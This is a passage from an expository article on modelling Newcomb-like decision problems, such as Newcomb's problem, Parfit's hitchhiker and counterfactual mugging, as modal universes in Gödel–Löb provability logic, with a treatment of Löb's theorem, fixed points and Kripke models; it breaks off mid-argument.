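# Newcomb-like decision problems as modal universes in provability logic

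## Newcomb's problem, agents as programs, and the logic of provability

In decision theory, a modal universe is a list of logical formulas, one for each way a situation could turn out, of which exactly one is true. Researchers use these lists to describe Newcomb-like problems, in which a decision-maker's payoff depends partly on a prediction of its choice. The decision-maker is also a list of formulas, one for each available action, and a finite calculation determines which action it takes and which outcome follows. The formulas belong to Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), whose one special symbol, □, means "is provable in arithmetic".

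The approach developed between 2011 and 2015 among a small group of people, most with ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It combines the philosophical debate over Newcomb's problem with the part of mathematical logic that came out of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, two subjects that are rarely brought together.

### Newcomb's problem

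Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

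| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. Then one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing of $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

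Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's choice cannot change it. If q is the probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Two-boxing is therefore better for every q, and it is better in both columns of the table.

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer that the problem is an odd one that rewards irrationality. They can grant that, before the prediction, a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box, and still hold that the act of one-boxing is a mistake.

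According to the encyclopedia, a problem is Newcomb-like when an inferior act is correlated with a good state of the world that it does not cause. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program is Newcomb-like because each copy's cooperation is evidence of the other's but does not cause it. Such problems do not require perfect prediction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the example of an artificial agent whose programmers can predict its choices with 90% accuracy.

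### What "updateless" means

Wei Dai proposed a third answer, updateless decision theory (UDT), in 2009. The logical work was meant to make this answer precise. Soares and Fallenstein find two ideas in UDT.

The first gives the theory its name. A policy is a map from possible observations to actions. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with a blackmailer who can predict a stock-trading program. The blackmailer has a virus that will cost both parties at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, and he will release it only if he is quite sure of payment. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, and causal decision theory recommends it. But refusing is the better policy when judged beforehand, because a blackmailer who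 foresees a refusal never releases the virus. An updateless agent therefore refuses, even after it observes that the virus has been released.

The second idea is Dai's view that an agent chooses the output of an algorithm. That output is the same wherever the algorithm runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. The agent can therefore soundly reason that if its algorithm outputs one-boxing, the opaque box is full, even though the act doesn't cause the box to be full.

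In Newcomb's problem the agent makes no observation that could distinguish one case from another, so a policy is just an action and only the second idea matters. The same is true of most of the formal problems that researchers have studied with modal universes. Where observations matter, one can read "action 1, action 2, …" as a numbered list of policies without changing the mathematics.

### Universes and agents as programs

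If the choice is the output of an algorithm, the natural next step is to write everything as programs. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev did so in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A universe program U() takes no input and returns the payoff. Along the way it calls an agent program A(), which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. In slightly altered form, his Newcomb universe runs:

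```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # prediction
    if A() == 1:                          # choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor is now a line of code that runs the agent. If A() returns 1, both calls return 1 and the payoff is $1,000,000. If A() returns 2, the payoff is $1,000. No run of the program reaches the other two cells of the payoff table.

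A causal decision theorist may feel that this begs the question. The two calls are separate events, and causal decision theory holds the first constant while varying the second, which happens later. The formalism does not allow this, because "A() returns 1" is a single mathematical statement, true of both calls or of neither. It therefore does not refute two-boxing, but assumes UDT's view of what a choice is and is used to derive the consequences. Howard Sobel, a causal decision theorist, has argued that the case for two-boxing still holds even if the prediction is certain to be accurate.

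The agent finds out what its actions lead to by using the source code of U and its own source code, which it has through quining. Quining is a way of writing a program so that it can reconstruct its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The diagonal lemma provides the same kind of self-reference for formulas. Given any property C of formulas, there is a sentence B that is provably equivalent to "B has property C". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use "quining" loosely for both tools in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

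With all that code in hand, the agent might simply run U and see what happens. But U calls A, which would run U again, which would call A, and so on without end. The universe may run the agent, then, but the agent may not run the universe. It has to reason about U from outside, and in this line of work that means looking for proofs. Two statements are easy to prove from the text of U alone, without a glance at how A works: "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". An agent that finds these two and acts on the better one takes the opaque box. (It must also avoid being misled by other, less honest proofs, which turns out to be the hard part.)

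An agent of this kind does not need to be told where its copies are in the universe. If someone scrambles the code of U into a provably equivalent program, the same two implications remain provable and the agent behaves as before.

### The provability oracle

If a statement has a proof, an agent that checks all possible proofs in order will eventually find it. Otherwise, the search never stops and the agent never acts. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart in general.

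Slepnev's remedy was to assume a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. If the program searches for a proof of φ and stops when it finds one, the oracle's answer shows whether φ is provable. Slepnev's agent uses its oracle only for this, so "provability oracle" is a better name.

The obvious alternative to an oracle is to limit the length of the proofs. Slepnev had two complaints about the earlier versions of UDT that searched for proofs. A length limit is an arbitrary constant that the decision problem doesn't determine. Without a limit, an agent that acts on the first proof it finds may stop at a misleading one, so its behaviour depends on the order in which it lists proofs. With an oracle, the agent's choice depends only on which statements are provable, but nobody can run such an agent as described. Soares and Fallenstein consider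 this acceptable because they want a definition of choosing well, not a practical algorithm. Barasz and colleagues add that logicians have versions of the key theorem for proofs of limited length, so similar results should hold for real programs with large enough limits.

### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

The proofs are usually in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. PA has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with a scheme of induction. It describes only numbers, but texts, programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them. "The number p codes a proof of the formula with code x" is therefore a statement of arithmetic, and so is "such a p exists". The second statement expresses inside PA that the formula is provable in PA, and □φ abbreviates this statement for a formula φ. Statements about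 what a program returns, even a program with an oracle, can also be translated into arithmetic, so "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" is a sentence that PA may or may not prove.

Martin Löb isolated three facts about the box, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives as follows:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

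The first fact is about what PA proves. It does not imply that PA proves φ → □φ for every φ, since many sentences are true but not provable.

What about the opposite direction, □φ → φ? Everything PA proves is true, so every sentence of this form is true. One would expect PA to prove them all. Löb's theorem, from the mid-1950s, is that PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. The derivation starts from a peculiar sentence B, which the diagonal lemma supplies and which amounts to "if I am provable, then φ":

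B ↔ (□B → φ).

Assume that PA proves □φ → φ, and reason inside PA. Suppose B is provable. Then □B → φ is provable, since it is equivalent to B. By the third fact, □B is provable too, so φ is provable. This shows □B → □φ, which together with the assumption gives □B → φ, which is equivalent to B. So PA proves B, and by the first fact it also proves □B. From □B and □B → φ, it obtains φ.

Löb's theorem has practical consequences for agents that act on proofs. Suppose a program takes a certain action whenever PA proves that it will take that action. Then the statement "if PA proves that the program takes the action, the program takes it" is true by construction, and PA can prove this statement from the source code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the program takes the action, and because PA proves this, the program does take it.

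Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Take φ to be ⊥, a contradiction. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent, since it proves no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this sentence, then it also proves ⊥, so a consistent PA does not prove its own consistency. Readers often stumble on the equivalence of □⊥ → ⊥ and ¬□⊥. Patrick LaVictoire, discussing his lecture notes *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, explained that "2+2=5 is not provable" is logically the same as "if 2+2=5 were provable, then 2+2=5".

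PA cannot prove its own consistency, and this also prevents it from proving that any sentence is unprovable in PA. A contradiction implies every sentence, so if PA proved that even one sentence had no proof in PA, it would also prove its own consistency. When an agent searches for a proof in PA and there is none, PA therefore cannot prove that none exists.

### The logic GL

None of this reasoning used the fine structure of arithmetic. It used the three facts and the diagonal lemma, and GL extracts that part. Its formulas contain propositional variables, the ordinary connectives, ⊥ and the box. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of two further forms:

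- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The second axiom formalizes Löb's theorem. There are two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from A infer □A. GL can derive Löb's third fact, □A → □□A, so it is not listed as an axiom.

GL does not include the axiom □A → A, which holds in modal logics where the box means "it is necessary that" or "someone knows that". Adding it would make GL inconsistent. Taking ⊥ for A gives □⊥ → ⊥. The second rule, necessitation, then gives □(□⊥ → ⊥), from which the Löb axiom yields □⊥, and ⊥ follows.

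A translation of a modal formula into arithmetic replaces each variable with an arithmetical sentence and the box with PA's provability predicate. The soundness theorem states that if GL proves a formula, PA proves every translation of it. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved the converse, the completeness theorem, which states that if PA proves every translation of a formula, GL proves the formula. GL therefore proves exactly the propositional principles about provability in PA that PA itself can prove.

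Working in GL helps because an algorithm can decide what GL proves, using memory that grows only polynomially in the length of the formula, while no algorithm can decide what PA proves. In practice, people often reason about PA to reach conclusions about GL. Benja Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* (2014) recommends forgetting the axioms and arguing informally about PA, since the two theorems imply that the conclusion also holds for GL. The primer also lists two facts that the later definitions use. Formulas that GL proves equivalent are interchangeable everywhere, even inside boxes. A self-referring definition has a solution, unique up to provable equivalence, if every self-reference occurs inside a box.

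Modal universes consist of closed formulas, which are formulas without variables. A closed formula has only one translation into a sentence about the natural numbers, so it is either true or false. But a true closed formula may be unprovable. For example, ¬□⊥ is true because PA is consistent, but neither PA nor GL proves it. Formulas with the same truth value also can't always be substituted for each other inside □. Both ¬□⊥ and ⊤ are true, but □⊤ is true and □¬□⊥ is false. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because an agent's action depends on which formulas are true, while what it can find out beforehand depends on which are provable.

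### Stronger systems: PA+1, PA+2 and beyond

One way to narrow the gap is to give the agent more axioms. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. GL can express these axioms with the box it already has. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes the new axiom, that is, when PA proves □⊥. So "PA+1 is consistent" is written ¬□□⊥. In general, PA+ℓ is PA with the axiom ¬□^ℓ⊥, where □^ℓ is a row of ℓ boxes, and PA+0 is PA itself.

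To prove φ with the help of an extra axiom is to prove, without it, that the axiom implies φ. Provability in PA+ℓ, for which the symbol is □_ℓ φ, is therefore also a formula of GL:

| System | Added axiom | "φ is provable in it", in GL |
|---|---|---|
| PA | none | □φ |
| PA+1 | ¬□⊥ | □(¬□⊥ → φ) |
| PA+2 | ¬□□⊥ | □(¬□□⊥ → φ) |
| PA+ℓ | ¬□^ℓ⊥ | □(¬□^ℓ⊥ → φ) |

Every axiom in the table is true, and each system proves strictly more than the one above it. Barasz and colleagues show what one step adds with DefectBot, a program that defects against everybody. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, since PA never proves that a statement is unprovable in PA. PA+1 does prove this, because a proof that DefectBot cooperates, together with the proof that it defects, would make PA inconsistent, and the new axiom rules that out. Similarly,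 suppose a program always takes both boxes and the predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. The opaque box is then empty, which PA+1 can prove but PA cannot.

A strong enough axiom of the form ¬□^ℓ⊥ settles any given closed modal formula, making it either provable or refutable. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* uses this result, which appears in George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability*. Such axioms don't settle every sentence of arithmetic, but they do settle the formulas in decision problems written entirely in closed modal formulas.

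### From the halting oracle to modal universes

Slepnev's agent of December 2011, whose basic idea he credited to Vladimir Nesov and himself, was still a program, and he proved that it one-boxes by going through its steps. The move to modal logic came through game theory. Barasz and colleagues studied programs that read each other's source code and then play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a setting they describe as analogous to Newcomb's problem. Their simplest interesting player, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let A and B be the statements that the first and second of two separately written FairBots cooperate. From their code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A, hence □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and by Löb's theorem A ∧ B. Both FairBots therefore cooperate, a result Slepnev had found earlier in an unpublished draft.

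The argument uses only the two modal formulas that describe the programs, not the programs' text. Barasz and colleagues made that the basis of a general theory of "modal agents", in which a computer can work out the agents' moves against one another from their formulas alone. In late 2014 Slepnev proposed treating UDT in the same way, with the agent's action as a formula that refers to the outcome inside a box. Fallenstein, who co-wrote the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, agreed in the primer that provability logic was the right tool, and over the following winter defined a decision problem in general terms as a universe with a slot for an agent, and a decision theory as an agent with a slot for a universe.

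## Writing a decision problem as a list of modal formulas

Fallenstein's definitions all rely on the condition that a list of modal formulas is *provably exclusive and exhaustive*, which means that GL proves that exactly one formula on the list is true. The pair □⊥, ¬□⊥ meets this condition, as does any formula paired with its negation. The list □⊥, (¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥), ¬□□⊥ also meets it, because GL proves □⊥ → □□⊥. The pair ¬□⊥, ⊥ does not, because although only the first formula is true, GL doesn't prove it and so can't prove that exactly one of the two is true.

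### The definitions

A *modal universe* is a list of closed formulas O₁, …, Oₖ that is provably exclusive and exhaustive, where Oᵢ means that outcome i occurs. For example, a bet that pays if PA is consistent is the universe (¬□⊥, □⊥), where outcome 1 is winning and outcome 2 is losing.

A decision-maker may like several outcomes equally, so Fallenstein groups outcomes into *preference levels*, with level 1 the best. If the decision-maker is indifferent between tea (O₁) and coffee (O₂) but prefers either to nothing (O₃), then U₁ is O₁ ∨ O₂ and U₂ is O₃. The shorter list is again provably exclusive and exhaustive, and from here on a universe has one formula per level. The levels record the order of the decision-maker's preferences but not how much better one level is than another.

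A *modal agent* is a list of closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ that meets the same condition, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. The agent (⊤, ⊥) takes action 1. The agent (¬□⊥, □⊥) also takes action 1, because PA is consistent, but PA can't prove that this agent does so. A predictor that relies on proofs in PA will therefore treat the two agents differently, even though they take the same action.

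A *modal decision problem* is a universe with a slot for an agent. It is a list of modal formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), or P(a) for short, where a stands for the letters a₁, …, aₘ. The problem (a₁, ¬a₁) gives the best outcome to an agent that takes action 1 and the second-best to any other. Putting the agent (⊤, ⊥) in the slot gives the universe (⊤, ¬⊤).

A *modal decision theory* is an agent that takes a universe as a parameter. It is written as a list of formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where u stands for u₁, …, uₙ. The formulas must also be fully modalized, meaning that every uᵢ is inside a box. For example, the theory (□u₁, ¬□u₁) takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs, and action 2 otherwise.

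Decision problems have no such requirement, so a₁ can appear outside a box, as it does in (a₁, ¬a₁). This difference expresses in modal logic the rule that a universe program may run the agent, while the agent may only reason about the universe. An unboxed a₁ stands for the action itself, which a universe program gets by running the agent. The formula □u₁ means that u₁ is provable, which an agent with a provability oracle can check without running anything. Fallenstein first suggested the asymmetry in a comment on Slepnev's 2014 proposal, *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which the AI Alignment Forum lists under Slepnev's user name and a later date, as cousin_it (2017).

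### Why each theory gets one result on each problem

The agent's formulas and the universe's formulas refer to each other, so it isn't obvious that any pair of lists satisfies both definitions at once. The fixed point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. If every p in a formula F(p) lies inside a box, then there is a formula B, without p or any new variables, such that GL proves B ↔ F(B). This solution is unique up to provable equivalence, because GL proves B ↔ C for any C such that GL proves C ↔ F(C). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the theorem independently in 1975, and most published proofs include an algorithm for computing B. For F(p) = ¬□p, the fixed point is a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and it can be computed as ¬□⊥.

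Modeling agents requires a version of the fixed point theorem for several equations, which *A primer on provability logic* states. One solves the first equation for its own letter, substitutes the solution into the second, solves that one for its letter, and continues through the list.

Given a theory T(u) and a problem P(a), the argument then runs as follows.

1. Replace each uⱼ in the theory by Pⱼ(a). Every uⱼ stood inside a box, so every letter a in the resulting formulas T(P(a)) stands inside a box too, even if it was unboxed in the problem.
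2. By the fixed point theorem there are closed formulas A₁, …, Aₘ for which GL proves Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)). They are the agent.
3. By uniqueness, any other list that satisfies these equivalences is provably equivalent to A. The theory's action on this problem is therefore well defined.
4. Let U be P(A). GL allows the substitution of provably equivalent formulas even inside boxes, so the outcome is well defined as well.

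A small example combines the theory (□u₁, ¬□u₁) with the problem (a₁, ¬a₁). Step 1 gives (□a₁, ¬□a₁), so A₁ has to satisfy A₁ ↔ □A₁. By Löb's theorem, the solution is ⊤. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets the best outcome.

Reversing the rewards gives the problem (¬a₁, a₁). The equation becomes A₁ ↔ □¬A₁, and its solution is □⊥. That formula is false, so the agent finds no proof and defaults to action 2. The agent again gets the best outcome, but this time PA doesn't prove that it will.

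### From program to formula

The definitions would be of little use if the formulas only resembled the programs they are meant to describe. *From halting oracles to modal logic* makes the connection exact with a two-action example, which in slightly altered form is:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 1 else 5

def A():
    if provable("A() == 1 implies U() == 10"): return 1
    if provable("A() == 2 implies U() == 10"): return 2
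    return 2
```

The second search makes no difference, since the agent returns 2 whether or not that search succeeds. The letter a stands for the sentence "A() returns 1", and u stands for "U() returns 10". From the code of U, PA proves u ↔ a. From the code of A, PA proves a ↔ □(a → u). Substituting the first equivalence into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves the tautology a → a, so the solution is ⊤, which means the agent returns 1 and receives 10.

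The sentence a is a long statement about code numbers and the behaviour of a program with an oracle, while ⊤ is a modal formula. Getting from one to the other takes a stronger form of uniqueness, which the primer also states. If PA proves that two sentences of arithmetic satisfy the same fully modalized equation, then PA proves the two equivalent. PA proves that a and ⊤ both satisfy the equation, so PA proves a. For the same reason, *From halting oracles to modal logic* requires PA to prove the equivalences between program and formula, rather than accepting a formula that captures the program only in some intuitive sense.

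Longer programs need more bookkeeping but no new idea. Suppose a program asks the oracle a fixed, finite set of questions. For each possible pattern of yes and no answers, one runs the code with those answers and notes which action it returns. The formula for an action is then the disjunction of all the patterns that lead to it. Slepnev worked out a case with a single yes-or-no action a and a single desirable outcome u. His agent looks for all provable implications from a or ¬a to u or ¬u, picks the one with the better outcome, and settles ties in favour of a. If it finds none, it chooses ¬a. Four questions have sixteen patterns of answers, which boil down to

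a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (□(a → ¬u) ∧ ¬□(¬a → u)).

With two actions and four outcomes, there are eight questions and 256 patterns. The formula would be tedious to write by hand, but a computer can write it.

These equations contain the agent's own action as well as the universe, whereas a decision theory T(u) contains only the universe. The fixed point theorem lets us solve for the action in terms of the universe alone. For example, solving a ↔ □(a → u) for a, this time leaving u as a variable, gives □u. This solution is correct because □u ↔ □(□u → u), where the right-to-left direction is the Löb axiom and the other is immediate. So an agent that acts if it can prove that acting leads to the best outcome follows the same theory, (□u₁, ¬□u₁), as an agent that acts if it can prove that the best outcome occurs. The primer adds that a variable boxed in the original equation stays boxed in the solution,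 so the result is always a legitimate decision theory.

### Four problems with a predictor that runs the agent

Read strictly, the condition on problems requires GL to prove exclusivity for every way of filling the slot, even one where a₁ and a₂ are both true. The list (a₁, a₂) fails this condition, so one has to write (a₁, ¬a₁) instead. Fallenstein considered a looser condition that assumes the slot holds a proper agent. This assumption is safe for problems because the theory's own list is exclusive and exhaustive whatever fills its slot, so the fixed point is always a proper agent. The encodings below use the looser condition because it makes them easier to read.

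**Newcomb's problem.** Let a₁ be one-boxing and a₂ two-boxing. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, gives each part of the story its own equation. The predictor forecasts one-boxing if and only if a₁ holds. The agent gets the thousand if and only if a₂ holds, and it gets the million if and only if the predictor forecast one-boxing. The levels are the four combinations:

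| Level | Payoff | Condition | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,001,000 | a₂, and forecast of one-boxing | a₂ ∧ a₁, which is ⊥ |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | a₁, and forecast of one-boxing | a₁ |
| 3 | $1,000 | a₂, and forecast of two-boxing | a₂ |
| 4 | $0 | a₁, and forecast of two-boxing | a₁ ∧ a₂, which is ⊥ |

The problem is therefore P(a) = (⊥, a₁, a₂, ⊥). One could delete the impossible levels, but that would do part of the agent's reasoning for it.

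**Transparent Newcomb.** In this variant the second box is transparent too, so the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor puts the million in if and only if the agent would one-box on seeing it. The agent's choice can now depend on what it sees, so the letters must stand for policies. There are four policies, because the agent has two possible actions for each of two possible observations.

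| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | one-box | one-box | full, $1,000,000 |
| a₂ | one-box | two-box | full, $1,000,000 |
| a₃ | two-box | one-box | empty, $0 |
| a₄ | two-box | two-box | empty, $1,000 |

With the same four levels as before, P(a) = (⊥, a₁ ∨ a₂, a₄, a₃). The policies a₁ and a₂ tie because they differ only in what the agent would do if it saw an empty box, and under either policy it never sees one.

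Writing the problem as formulas also reveals a fault in some versions of the story, where the predictor "fills the box if the agent will one-box". Let f mean that the box is full. For the policy a₂, this rule becomes f ↔ f, which leaves open whether the box is full. For a₃, it becomes f ↔ ¬f, which is a contradiction. The story needs to specify which observation the predictor gives the agent when it runs the agent.

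**Parfit's hitchhiker.** A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert without cash. The hitchhiker could pay $100 after reaching town, and the driver, who can predict him, gives him a ride only if he would pay. The hitchhiker's only choice is whether to pay in town. Let a₁ be the policy of paying and a₂ the policy of refusing. From best to worst, the outcomes are a free ride, a ride with payment, and being left in the desert. A free ride is impossible because the driver would have to predict payment and the hitchhiker would then have to refuse, so P(a) = (⊥, a₁, a₂). A hitchhiker who follows a₂ never reaches town, so he never actually refuses. The letter a₂ describes what he would do there, and the driver's prediction depends only on that.

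In **counterfactual mugging**, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. Let a₁ be paying when asked and a₂ refusing. A closed formula is either true or false, so it can't express a coin toss. The usual remedy, which Abram Demski supplied in a comment on the post by cousin_it, is to let the outcomes stand for expected values. Paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0. If the prediction could be wrong, there would be two more outcomes, $5,000 for an agent that refuses after being predicted to pay and −$50 for one that pays after being predicted to refuse. From best to worst, the list is (⊥, a₁, a₂, ⊥), the same as for Newcomb's problem.

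In this encoding, whoever writes the universe calculates the probabilities before any logical reasoning begins. Demski warned that expected values are often intractable in complicated situations. The method is still quite flexible for toy problems. For example, it handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent and then reports the wrong answer 1% of the time. The two levels are then the expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing, and P(a) is (a₁, a₂).

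Slepnev's version of the absent-minded driver, adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, combines policies with chance. To get home, the driver must continue at the first of two identical intersections and exit at the second. He cannot remember which one he is at, but he sees a fair coin flip at each. A policy assigns "continue" or "exit" to heads and to tails. If he always continues or always exits, he never gets home. If he continues on heads and exits on tails, he gets home only when the flips are heads and then tails, which is one case in four. The opposite policy succeeds equally often. Slepnev ranks the outcomes by the number of cases in which the driver gets home, so the two mixed policies tie and the constant ones rank last.

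Counterfactual mugging is the clearest example of how the encoding can determine which action is best. Someone who thinks that an agent should take account of the coin once it has landed tails would encode the problem differently, with the levels $0 and −$100 and the list (a₂, a₁), and refusing would then be best. The logic works equally well on either list, so a defender of updateless decision theory needs a separate argument for evaluating policies in advance.

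### When the boxes matter

None of these lists contains a box. Each is a table that assigns a level to every policy, so anyone can pick the best row without knowing provability logic. PA proves every row by propositional reasoning alone. cousin_it describes "fair" deterministic problems as those in which every choice provably implies an outcome, and remarks that his approach obviously gives the right answer on exactly these problems. The four classic puzzles are therefore rather easy tests of a decision theory once they are written in this form.

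Boxes start to matter when the universe itself reasons by proof. If the predictor fills the box only when PA proves that the agent one-boxes, □a₁ takes the place of a₁ in the forecast, and Newcomb's problem becomes

(a₂ ∧ □a₁, a₁ ∧ □a₁, a₂ ∧ ¬□a₁, a₁ ∧ ¬□a₁).

GL can no longer reduce the first and last levels to ⊥.

The formulas also matter when the table of actions and outcomes is hard to prove. Consider a problem with two actions where level 1, the best outcome, is (a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □⊥) and level 2 is its negation. Since PA is consistent, the outcome depends only on the action, and action 1 gets the best outcome. PA can't prove that row of the table but PA+1 can, so an agent's success may depend on which system it searches for proofs in.

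### Errors to check for

The most common mistake is to list outcomes that aren't mutually exclusive or aren't exhaustive. Suppose a predictor searches for a proof of one-boxing and for a proof of two-boxing, and somebody lists the possibilities as □a₁ and □a₂. The list isn't exhaustive, because PA may prove neither, and it isn't exclusive, because PA can't rule out that it proves both. Putting the searches in order fixes both problems: □a₁, then ¬□a₁ ∧ □a₂, then ¬□a₁ ∧ ¬□a₂. You can quickly check a list without □ by making each action letter true in turn, with the others false, and confirming that exactly one formula is true each time. Checking a list with □ requires a proof in GL.

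An unboxed universe letter in the agent is a more serious problem, because the agent may then not exist or not be unique. With the theory (¬u₁, u₁) and the problem (a₁, ¬a₁), A₁ must be equivalent to its own negation, so there is no such agent. With the theory (u₁, ¬u₁) and the same problem, the condition is A₁ ↔ A₁, which every closed formula satisfies, so the definition doesn't pick out a particular action. Some equations with unboxed letters do have a unique solution, such as p ↔ (p ∨ ⊤). Boxing the letter is a sufficient condition for a solution, and finding a necessary condition is an open problem (see *fixed point theorem of provability logic*). In practice it is simplest to box every universe letter.

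The notation P(a) can mislead because it looks like a function that one can evaluate at "action 1". For example, the problem (□a₁, ¬□a₁) rewards an agent if PA proves that it takes action 1. If we substitute (⊤, ⊥) for (a₁, a₂), the agent takes action 1 and the first formula becomes □⊤, which is true. If we substitute (¬□⊥, □⊥), the agent still takes action 1, but the first formula becomes □¬□⊥, which is false. Since the same action leads to two different outcomes, "the outcome of action 1" has no meaning in this problem. The phrase does have a meaning when all the action letters are outside boxes, as in the four classic puzzles.

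Even there, an agent looks for proofs of A₁ → Uⱼ rather than evaluating P at each action in turn. A₁ and Uⱼ are the closed formulas that come out of the fixed point, so neither contains a variable that could be set to a hypothetical value. cousin_it, writing about a single action and outcome, says that the outcome depends on the action only implicitly, because the action's formula contains the code number of the outcome's formula. If the agent does not take action 1, then A₁ is false, so A₁ → Uⱼ is true for every j, whatever row 1 of the table contains.

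## Computing the outcome on a Kripke model

The fixed point theorem guarantees that a modal decision theory has one well-defined action and outcome on each modal decision problem. One way to find them is to solve the equations for closed formulas and then work out which are true, but filling in a truth table is usually quicker. Each row of the table is a point of a simple model, and after a few rows the entries stop changing. The last row gives the agent's action and the outcome.

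### The linear model

In modal logic, a Kripke model is a collection of "worlds", with a rule for which worlds are visible from which. Each formula is true or false at each world. The Boolean connectives work as usual, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world visible from it.

The model for closed formulas has worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on in a line, and exactly the worlds 0 to k−1 are visible from world k. No world is visible from world 0, so every box is true there, even □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. Continuing in this way gives:

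| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | false |

World 0 is like a situation in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. No world on the line matches the real situation, because the formulas □^ℓ⊥ are all false in the natural numbers, while at least one of them is true at each world. The real situation corresponds to what holds at all sufficiently high worlds.

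The table also shows the effect of adding axioms. The formula □_ℓ φ, which means that PA+ℓ proves φ, abbreviates □(¬□^ℓ⊥ → φ). At worlds below ℓ, ¬□^ℓ⊥ is false, so the implication is true whatever the value of φ. The truth of □_ℓ φ at world k therefore depends only on the value of φ at worlds ℓ to k−1, and a larger ℓ excludes more of the low worlds.

A single line is enough for closed formulas, which are formulas without variables. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite transitive irreflexive tree. Transitive means that a world visible from a visible world is also visible, and irreflexive means that no world is visible from itself. The rank of a world is the number of steps in the longest path down from it. From a world of rank k, at least one world of each lower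 rank is visible, and none of rank k or higher. The value of a closed formula at a world therefore depends only on the world's rank, and is the same at every world of rank k as at world k of the line. So GL proves a closed formula if and only if the formula is true at every world of the line.

This argument fails for formulas with variables, because a variable can be true at one world and false at another of the same rank. For example, the formula □(□p → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p) is true at every world of the line, whatever values p and q have. But it is false at a world from which two dead ends are visible, one where only p is true and one where only q is true, so GL does not prove it. Icard and Joosten (2012), in *Provability and Interpretability Logics with Restricted Realizations*, study provability logics whose variables may stand only for sentences from a specified set. For several natural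 choices of theory and set, the resulting logic is the logic of linear frames. The letters in a decision problem are similarly restricted, since they always stand for closed formulas.

### Why the values settle

The depth of a formula is the largest number of boxes nested inside one another. A closed formula of depth d has the same value at world d and at all later worlds, which we can show by induction on d. A formula of depth 0 has no boxes, so its value never changes. If □φ has depth d, then φ has depth d−1, and by induction its value is constant from world d−1 on. At any world k ≥ d, the value of □φ depends on φ at worlds 0 to k−1, but the worlds after d−1 make no difference because φ has the same value there as at d−1. Connectives add no depth, and a compound formula can change value only where one of its parts does. The bound is exact for □^ℓ⊥, which has depth ℓ and first becomes false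 at world ℓ.

The final value of a closed formula is also its truth value as a statement about the natural numbers. This is clear for ⊥, and the connectives preserve it, so only the box needs an argument:

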